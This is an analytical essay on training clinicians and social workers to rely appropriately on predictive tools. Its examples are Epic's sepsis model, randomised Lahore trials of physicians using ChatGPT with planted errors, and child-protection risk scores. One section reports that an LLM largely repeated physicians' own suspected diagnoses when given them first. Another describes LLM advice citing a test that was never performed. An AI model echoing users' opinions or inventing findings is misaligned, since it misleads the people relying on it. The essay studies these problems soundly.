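Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first version was a regression formula with the same coefficients at every hospital. The new one combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction.

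Many hospitals kept the old version, and researchers kept finding problems with it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when tested only on data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders partly reflects that suspicion. An operator who treats its alert as an independent opinion counts the same evidence twice. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the old version in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

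The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set so that each version found 60% of cases, positive predictive value rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers used just the scores from before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis. In one such test of their own, Dutta and colleagues removed scores from after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, and found a larger drop in AUC, from 0.89 to 0.75.

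The new version's scores are also unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Epic recommends disregarding these early scores. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Counting these patients as misses lowers the share of sepsis cases the system found there from 60% to about 42%.

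How researchers count alerts can affect the results as much as which version of the model they test. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. They first judged each stay by its highest score, using only the last eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Both results would probably have been better if the hospitals had trained the model on their own patients.

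### What the AUC could not tell staff

To work out how many alerts will be false, staff need to know the threshold and the local rate of sepsis. The AUC reflects neither, so it is a poor guide to the number of false alerts, as the results from the four health systems show. The counts below follow from the rates that Wong and colleagues reported, with each threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases.

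| Per 1,000 visits | AUC | Threshold | Sepsis cases | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 41 | 25 | about 160 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 64 | 38 | about 110 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 35 | 21 | about 60 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 18 | 11 | about 40 | 20% |

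MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were less likely to be right than those in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also differ. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan and nowhere else in the table, so a nurse who changes hospitals can't rely on what the scores meant at the previous one. The score is not a probability either, and Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

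Mingels and colleagues interviewed clinicians in the Netherlands who had also noticed the problem with the AUC, though they were not discussing Epic's model. One said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 still isn't good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity doesn't suit the question. Another could work out what the performance measures meant each time, but couldn't immediately tell whether a value was good. Participants suggested reporting false positives and false negatives instead, which clinicians know from their medical training.

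### What staff were told

All four health systems had used the old version for their alerts. When they switched, they changed only the model behind the alert and kept the rest of the clinical workflow the same. This made the researchers' comparison cleaner, but an alert was now roughly twice as likely to be right. Staff who had learned to dismiss the old alerts had good reason to take the new ones more seriously, if they knew about the change.

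None of these evaluations reports whether anyone told them. Epic gives its customers details of how it developed the model, but it is unclear how much of this reached the wards, or what training nurses and doctors received on either version. The case can therefore show what staff needed to know, but not whether better training would have changed what they did.

In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) suggests that doctors and nurses may not have known how the local rate of sepsis affects what an alert means. This is plausible, given how poorly physicians do on mammogram problems, but she offers it as a hypothesis and notes that no validated test of clinicians' AI literacy exists.

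### What a lesson on sepsis alerts should contain

Training should start with the local positive predictive value, which the hospital should count from its own alerts, not calculate from the supplier's figures. The usual base-rate calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group of patients, but for this model they vary. The table applies the overall sensitivity (62%) and specificity (87.6%) from Tuttle and colleagues' study to three age groups and compares the results with the observed values.

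| Age | Patients with sepsis | Calculated positive predictive value | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 3% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 12% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 27% | 14% |

The calculation gets the order of the age groups backwards. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but an alert was less likely to be right in the oldest group because specificity was 68%, compared with 99% in the youngest. Older patients probably have more abnormal readings for other reasons. The figure for the youngest group is imprecise because it rests on about 19 true alerts, but the result for the oldest group is reliable. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the old version of the model, which did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients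 with several conditions. Natural frequencies are still the right way to present the numbers, but they have to be calculated from the ward's own patients.

Staff also need to weigh the harm of missing a case against the harm of a false alert. At the 2021 Michigan rates, there were about seven false alerts for each true one, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if missing a case of sepsis does more than seven times as much harm as an unnecessary response. This is easily true of a ten-minute bedside check, which adds up to about 80 minutes of work per case found, but much less obvious for a course of antibiotics. If the aim is to find patients whose treatment would otherwise be late, the same checks take more than six hours per patient found. Dutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the new version, which was useful only where a false alert did little harm. Training should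 teach staff to treat an alert of this quality as a reason to look at the patient.

The third topic is what the absence of an alert means, which the Berlin simulator experiments suggest needs separate training. In Michigan, the old version's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are free of the condition, was 95%, but 93% of all patients there had no sepsis. The absence of an alert therefore lowered a patient's risk only from 6.6% to 5.4%. With the new version at the same hospital, it lowered the risk from about 4% to 2%. That is useful, but not enough to justify overruling a nurse who thinks a patient looks septic.

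An alert may also be missing because the patient is in the first hour and has no blood count yet, or because the hospital has paused the alerts, as Michigan did. Many hospitals also mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A nurse who has dismissed an alert at noon should therefore not treat the absence of alerts that afternoon as evidence about the patient's condition.

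### Practising on past failures

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, propose training clinicians on past episodes in which a model's performance got worse. In their example, participants in a simulation work through a period when the Epic model's alerts were right less and less often. They would have to recognise the signs of alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so many alerts are false, and practise a structured way of overriding the system. The researchers suggest adding this training, at little cost, to simulation courses that hospitals already run.

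They report no test of the idea. The Berlin experiments give some reason for optimism, but practice helped trainees only with the kind of failure they had met, so an exercise with only false alerts would probably not help them notice cases the system misses.

Fosset and colleagues also describe the example incorrectly. They write that the Epic model's performance declined substantially over time and that it identified only 7% of the sepsis cases it was meant to detect. The Michigan validation covered a single period of about ten months and did not show a decline. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and the 7% figure includes only flagged patients who had not received timely antibiotics. The COVID-19 study documents a change over time, but only in the number of alerts. A trainer who wants a real example of falling accuracy would have to find one in the hospital's own records by linking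 each month's alerts to the patients' eventual diagnoses.

Those records could supply a second episode, in which alerts became more frequent but stayed just as accurate. Without it, trainees might learn to distrust the system whenever alerts increase, which could be when more of their patients have sepsis.

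## Physicians who took a 20-hour AI literacy course

The sepsis evaluations don't report what training staff received. In three randomised trials run from Lahore, Pakistan, physicians took a defined course and then used ChatGPT's advice to diagnose written cases. ChatGPT is built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to produce text, so its mistakes come as fluent arguments and are harder to spot than a wrong score shown without explanation. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), led the trials.

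### What the course taught

The course covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the second trial. LUMS adds that the course taught physicians to recognise the AI's mistakes. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the preregistration of the first trial, set a minimum of only ten hours.

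The course is general AI literacy training. The registrations list its topics but not its exercises, so they don't show whether the physicians practised on planted errors. Such practice changed trainees' behaviour in the Berlin simulator, where a warning did not.

### Trained physicians with and without ChatGPT

The first trial randomised 60 physicians after they had taken the course, and 58 finished. All could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes (short written patient cases). For each one they listed possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the next steps. Graders scored the answers as percentages.

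*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, and both groups took about the same time per case. But GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed.

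The trial's abstract concludes that AI education is critical, and LUMS calls training essential. Neither conclusion follows from the comparison. Both groups took the course, so the trial measured only the effect of giving trained physicians an AI.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier American trial whose participants took no such course, which allows an indirect comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the trial's scores.

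| | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no course | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 11% |
| Pakistan, 20-hour course | 43% | 71% | about 83% | about 71% |

The last column divides the physicians' gain by the most they could have gained by copying the AI. The trained physicians achieved a much larger share of that possible gain, but they also started 31 points lower. Physicians who find the cases hard have more reason to accept the AI's answer, whether or not they are trained. The two trials also used different models and different physicians. The comparison makes a benefit from training plausible, but randomly assigning the course would have provided much stronger evidence.

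Sánchez calls the American trial the only randomised one of open-ended diagnostic reasoning and concludes that AI has not improved physicians' performance on such tasks, but the Lahore trial found a large improvement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another randomised study, suggests that AI may help physicians more when they also get literacy training.

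### Three planted errors

The second trial, in the summer of 2025, tested the effect of wrong advice. Forty-four physicians who had completed the 20-hour course diagnosed six vignettes in 75 minutes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers gave 22 of them unaltered recommendations and deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for the other 22.

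Azra Bihorac, an academic physician who teaches AI in medicine, describes one of these errors in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (2026). The patient was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the link between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells, and cited an electromyogram (a test of muscle activity) that was not in the case.

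| | Clean advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors planted in three of them. Physicians given error-free advice got on average about 5.4 of the six diagnoses right, and those given flawed advice about 4.6. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, roughly one in three planted errors made the physician miss the diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest never saw the errors, then among those who did, probably 40% to 50% of the errors led to a missed diagnosis.

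The two rows of the table are not independent evidence. Under the original plan in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the first-choice diagnosis earned at most two points, the same as a fully correct next step. A later registry record, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), gives the diagnosis up to 18 points and a fully correct next step only one. The later score therefore depends mostly on whether the physician named the right disease. This is reasonable to measure, but it means scores from the first two trials can't be compared directly. In particular, the 73.3% with flawed advice and the 42.6% without AI don't show that even bad advice helps. The second trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether its physicians would have done better without it.

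A more serious limit is that all 44 physicians had taken the course. The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable to wrong advice, but not how vulnerable they would have been without the training. If untrained physicians lost 25 points on the same cases, the course would have prevented almost half of the damage. If they lost 14, as the trained physicians did, it would have prevented none. If they lost 8, it would have made things worse, perhaps because hours of practice with ChatGPT had taught physicians to like it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need four groups, made up of trained and untrained physicians with either clean or flawed advice.

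The Lahore study had no untrained group, and its result can't be compared directly with that of a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac cites. In that experiment, 457 American clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw systematically biased AI predictions, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help. The difference in Lahore was similar, at 14 points, but there the comparison was with physicians who had good advice, whereas Jabbour's team compared the clinicians with their own unaided accuracy. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the course was useless.

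### Is the problem automation at all?

One could object to calling this automation bias, because wrong information from any source can mislead people. A physician who got the same information about ALS from a respected neurologist might well have followed it too. On this view, the trial shows that physicians use advice, as they should, and make worse decisions when the advice is bad.

A proper test of the objection would present the same planted errors under two labels, one attributing them to an AI and the other to a specialist. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study that comes fairly close. Internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. The West Point cadets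 also responded similarly to AI and human advisers.

So the objection is probably right that the physicians had no special weakness for machines. The errors are still just as harmful, and people can show automation bias without trusting machines more than colleagues. But if physicians accept ChatGPT's advice for the same reasons they accept a colleague's, lessons on how LLMs work may help less than practice in checking any diagnosis against the findings. A few lessons would still be specific to AI. An LLM can fluently cite an electromyogram that nobody performed, which a colleague is unlikely to do, and a physician can learn to check that every finding in the advice is also in the patient's record.

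A course also shouldn't teach general scepticism of AI advice, because whether a physician should take the advice depends on how accurate the physician and the AI usually are on that kind of case. The table shows what each combination of physician and AI accuracy would imply.

| | AI usually right | AI usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician usually right** | Either can be relied on, and a disagreement is worth a second look | Physician should keep their own diagnosis |
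| **Physician usually wrong** | Physician should usually accept the advice | Neither answer is safe, so the case needs more tests or another specialist |

General scepticism is right only in the right-hand column. In the lower left it does harm, and the usual advice to have a human check the output may also be wrong there. According to an essay described in Medical Economics, when AI alone outperformed humans, adding a person to double-check it lowered performance. Medical Economics also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The first Lahore trial had the same pattern on average.

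However, a physician with a patient doesn't know which of these four situations applies. GPT-4o was better overall in the first trial, but the physicians were better in nearly a third of cases. If someone has collected the data, a course can teach which types of case tend to fall into each situation, though not whether the recommendation on the screen is bad. Qazi's comment about missed warning signs is a start towards identifying those types.

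### Experience as protection

Knowing the job well should help with that. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

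| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Only the most experienced radiologists were clearly better than the beginners at handling wrong suggestions, and even they got fewer than half of those images right. The moderately experienced group did hardly better than the beginners. When the suggestions were right (first column), the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that assesses its staff only while the AI is working well can't tell who would notice a failure.

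Because every image came with a suggestion, the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the 12 images without one, and those images may have been harder. Sánchez classes evidence from simulated readings like this one as a signal that needs further testing. Even so, the falls of 37 to 60 points are probably too large for harder images to explain entirely.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a similar split among clinicians diagnosing autism, who were right 62.5% of the time when the decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it didn't. The aid helped inexperienced clinicians most, so those who benefit most from good advice may also be least able to recognise bad advice. Participants seemed somewhat more confident when the aid was on, but their confidence was not related to whether it was right.

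### A traffic light beside the advice

The third Lahore trial added information at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, all the physicians received recommendations with clinically significant errors in three of the six vignettes. As before, they could choose whether to look at the recommendations. According to its registry record at ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the trial required at least ten hours of training, including hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content.

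One group saw the recommendations alone. When physicians in the other group opened the advice, they also saw two cues:

- The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it is fallible.
- The second was a rating of the particular recommendation. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each stated how confident they were in it, and the average set the colour of a traffic light.

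The light was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 85% and 75% would average 85% and give a red light. Even a green light came with the standard safety warning.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain for cues that take a few seconds to read, though the interval includes very small gains.

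The gain is hard to interpret because it is an average over correct and incorrect recommendations. The cues may have helped physicians tell the two apart, or may have made them warier of all six recommendations. Because half of the recommendations were incorrect, wariness alone could have raised the average, as scepticism did in the experiment with emissions figures. Separate results for correct and incorrect recommendations would distinguish between these explanations.

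The physicians also saw the two cues together, and the cues may not have contributed equally. The overall accuracy figure came from standard test sets, but the recommendations in the trial were right only half the time, so physicians who took a high benchmark score at face value would have trusted the recommendations too much. The rating of each case is more likely to have produced the effect.

That rating may have been an easy task, however, because the researchers had planted the errors. When an LLM makes a mistake of its own, other LLMs may share the gap in knowledge that caused it and rate the wrong answer highly. GPT-5.1 was even rating advice from its own product. The traffic light should therefore be tested on natural errors before a hospital relies on it. The test is simple, since it needs only old cases with known diagnoses and no physicians.

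### Instruction beforehand or information at the time

The third trial shows that trained physicians can still benefit from cues about the case in front of them. Because both groups had taken a course, the trial can't show whether cues work better than training, or whether they would help people who had never learned to evaluate an LLM's answers.

Cues probably add something to a course, because physicians who have been taught that LLMs sometimes invent findings must still remember the lesson when they see a patient and decide when to apply it. The traffic light pointed to particular recommendations, which may also be why it seems to have worked when the word "Verify", which appeared beside every directive in Skitka's flight simulation, did not.

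But not every cue that varies from case to case works. Confidence scores had little effect on what laypeople did in the speed-dating experiment, and live recommendations about when to trust the model made Mozannar's participants perform worse. To work, a cue has to be accurate, and people have to understand and believe it.

Many medical chat tools now show citations, another kind of information at the moment of decision. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use them in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built an assistant that searches guidelines and textbooks before answering and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their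 own answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and the assistant right, and kept their right answer 64.6% of the time when the assistant was wrong. These averages combine results that differ greatly.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
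| Resisted wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians who thought a source backed the answer accepted right advice more often and resisted wrong advice much less often, as they would with a lower threshold for accepting advice. Trusting answers that seemed to have a source was still sensible on the whole. The assistant was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others, and physicians corrected 93 errors in the left-hand column while giving up only 15 correct answers.

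If anything, the physicians kept their own answers too often when they found no support for the assistant's answer. The assistant was right in 50 of these 75 disagreements, so always switching to its answer would have given 67% correct answers. The physicians mostly kept their own answers and got 40 right, or 53%. A course that taught "ignore the answer if the sources don't support it" would have reinforced this mistake.

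The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the sources at random. Physicians judged each source after seeing the assistant's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its source more favourably. Testing whether the sources themselves persuade physicians would require an experiment that attaches good, irrelevant or no sources to the same answers.

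In nearly half of the disagreements where the assistant's answer was wrong, physicians thought a source supported that answer, though none could really have done so. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that makes the answer correct. Trainees could practise on pairs of passages, one that answers the question and one that is only on the same topic. The software could also help, for instance by warning users when its search found little relevant evidence.

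### Who should do the checking?

Another proposal is for physicians to write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence is mixed. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 American physicians in which reasoning scores averaged 85% when physicians saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

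The first of these trials did find one thing worth teaching, which is that the AI often repeated the physician's diagnoses. When it was given the physician's list of three before answering, its own answer included all three in 48% of exchanges, compared with 3% when it answered first. If a physician tells the AI what they suspect and is reassured when it agrees, the AI may only be repeating their own opinion. This was an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, but the remedy is easy, since the physician can withhold the list until the AI has answered. A developer could also build this order into the software so that physicians don't have to remember it.

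Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that responsibility for oversight generally falls too much on users and too little on design. Companies that sell chat assistants warn users that the system can make mistakes and recommend checking important information. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, ask the user to approve actions along the way. The user thus also becomes the overseer, often with no information beyond the output they are supposed to check.

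The Lahore trials partly support this argument. Twenty hours of instruction did not stop physicians from following planted errors, and better information on the screen improved scores. But design can also mislead, as the citations did. The physicians who benefited had already learned how to evaluate an LLM's answers, so the trials do not show that the traffic light could replace a course.

A sensible division of work between software and physicians would depend on which has the relevant information. Software can compare ChatGPT's answer with the patient's record and flag an electromyogram that the record doesn't contain. It would do this more reliably than a tired physician who has had one lecture on invented findings. But it can't ask the patient when the weakness gets worse, or notice a detail that nobody entered. In the first trial, physicians did better than the AI on cases with warning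 signs and context it had missed, so the training hours would be best used on such cases.

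## Child-protection workers using a risk score

In the Lahore trials, ChatGPT's advice and the physician's own answer were both about the patient's disease, but in child protection a model may predict a different event from the one the worker has to judge. A hotline worker who takes a call about possible neglect must judge whether the child is in danger now, while the risk score may predict whether a court will remove the child from home within the next two years.

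### The score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe how it works in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, so the tool affects only the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. A call screener reviews the allegation and the family's records, then runs the tool. The tool uses past referrals, court and jail records, birth records and other county data, but not race, to score each child in the home from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest of these scores and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

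For some very high and very low scores, a notice replaces the number. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child is 16 or younger, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the notice recommends against investigating. The investigators who visit the family can't see the score.

According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county meant the tool to help with calls that leave a child's risk unclear, because workers can't systematically use hundreds of items of administrative data in each case. The score ranks children by the chance that a court will order their removal from home within two years if the county investigates. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) cites a 2019 internal county report in which the model had an AUC of 0.72 for predicting these removals.

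### Removal within two years and danger today

Removal is a reasonable event to predict because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records, and no database records whether a child was in danger on the day of the call. But a child's chance of removal can differ from the child's immediate danger. A violent relative who is staying for a week may endanger a child tonight without any court ever ordering a removal. A teenager whose family has a long record may have a high chance of removal even though today's report is only about missed school. Removal also depends on what the agency does, since, as one Allegheny screener told researchers, "we're the only ones that can remove the children."

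Suppose that, of 1,000 referred children, 100 are in danger now, 100 are children whom a court will remove within two years, and 40 are in both groups. A tool flags 150 of the 1,000 children, including 80 of the 100 whom a court will remove.

| | Counting later removals | Counting danger now |
|---|---|---|
| True cases among the 150 flagged children | 80 | about 37 |
| True cases among the 850 unflagged children | 20 | about 63 |
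| Sensitivity | 80% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 53% | 25% |

The right-hand column assumes that the score is related to danger only through later removal. The developers could truthfully report the left-hand column, and their test results would not reveal the right-hand one. Even a tool that predicted removal perfectly would flag 100 children and miss 60 of the children in danger.

Nobody knows the real overlap. Grimon and Mills studied a Colorado county that used a similar tool. Children with higher scores there later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, so such a score carries some information about harm.

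The same distinction affects how to read evaluations of the Allegheny tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and White families in the share of referrals that the county investigated, from about 11 percentage points to about 8. They also report fewer false positives and false negatives for both groups, but they defined these errors by whether the child was later removed from home, so the result is only indirect evidence about danger to the child. Two of the three authors lead a research programme on such tools.

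### What call screeners guessed

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The risk-scoring tool had been in use for about five years, but most knew very little about how it worked. They remembered some training, years earlier, in how to run it and view the score. Few recalled anyone telling them which information it used or how much each item counted.

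The county had published documents about the model online but told its own staff little about it, because the designers feared that workers who understood the model would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The workers instead formed partly correct beliefs about the model by experimenting. They bet on the score before running the tool, and sometimes reran it without a family member to see what changed.

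| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past referrals raise the score | They did |
| Younger alleged victims raise it | They did, for the most part |
| More people on the report raise it | More parents, alleged perpetrators and victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
| More contact with public services raises it | Some court and health records raised it, others lowered it, and welfare records had not counted since 2018 |
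| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The model had included broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

These beliefs mattered because workers used them to decide whether a family's score was "too high". A screener who thinks that a large number of children has raised the score will discount it, when in fact the number of children has lowered it. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information, and surprises like this made some workers distrust the tool altogether.

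Keeping the score's workings secret doesn't seem to have prevented manipulation, either. One participant admitted to using allegation categories sparingly to avoid raising the score unfairly. A course could explain what the score predicts and what information it leaves out without revealing the exact weights. That would give workers little help in manipulating the score.

Workers knew that the score covered the next two years, but they were thinking about immediate safety. Some thought the longer view was irrelevant to their job. Others were willing to use the score but didn't know how to combine it with their own judgement. The interviews were with 13 people in one office and are more than four years old, so the county's training may have changed since. Still, they show that telling staff what a model predicts isn't enough if nobody explains what to do with the prediction.

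### Training for critical use

Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance against a correct answer that suits both the model and the worker. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, point out that social work often has no such answer. They propose judging people by how they reach a decision, and define critical use as the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. For example, a screener who knows that a child's father is in prison and has no contact with the family can discount a score raised by the father's criminal record.

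The researchers had outlined possible exercises a year earlier in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022). In one, a simulation, workers would decide on real historical cases with the model's prediction beside them and get immediate feedback. In another, based on the screeners' betting game, trainees would guess the score and then learn how close they were. The two exercises would teach different skills, since someone can become very good at predicting a score without learning when to overrule it.

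In the 2023 randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's help. The practice was faster than learning on the job and put no family at risk. The novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. In explaining their decisions, they described using the written account of the case, which the model did not have, to decide when to rely on its prediction. The practice therefore seems to have taught them more than general scepticism, which would have made them disagree more often, but not in the same kinds of case as experienced workers.

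However, workers can make the same decisions as experienced colleagues and still fail to protect children. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to families after their recommendations, so even a veteran may have repeated the same mistake for years. Experience is a sensible standard where no better one exists, but trainers should also look for outside evidence of harm, such as hospital records.

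### A trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills used such records in a field experiment in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The experiment covered 4,681 children. The first time a household came up, the researchers randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden, and it kept that assignment for any later reports.

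The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years, with an AUC of 0.76. Unlike the Allegheny model, this one did not use the current allegation. Managers encouraged but did not require workers to consult the score, and told them it was meant to complement their judgement. Training before the trial used examples in which the score was a poor guide. In one, a child has no record, but there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. In another, a child from a family with a long record will probably get a high score, but the county should not investigate if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The teams also heard the full allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score.

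Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. The overall investigation rate did not change, but investigations shifted towards children who later turned out to have suffered harm and away from healthier ones. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

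The index result is barely statistically significant. The researchers specified the six outcomes in advance but not how they would combine them, and several of the separate outcomes were significant only when they limited the analysis to children referred in the first year. Even so, this is unusually good evidence that a risk score helped people outside a laboratory, and it is based on an outcome other than the one the model predicted.

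The discussion notes suggest that the score helped by leading teams that could see it to pay more attention to family structure and to changes in a family's circumstances, perhaps because they spent less effort looking up the family's history. The training may have encouraged this, but the trial can't show whether it did because, as in Lahore, all the participants had taken the training.

A second study suggests that such effects can fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-scoring referrals, mainly in the early months, but had no such effect on higher-scoring ones.

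### Why agreement is a poor test of training

An agency could easily count how often its staff follow the score, and Allegheny's screeners believed that their agency did so. They had heard about monthly meetings on how often they overrode the high-risk default. Some said they sometimes went along with the score against their own judgement. One screener claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the score, but Kawakami and colleagues watched that screener do so after seeing a high score.

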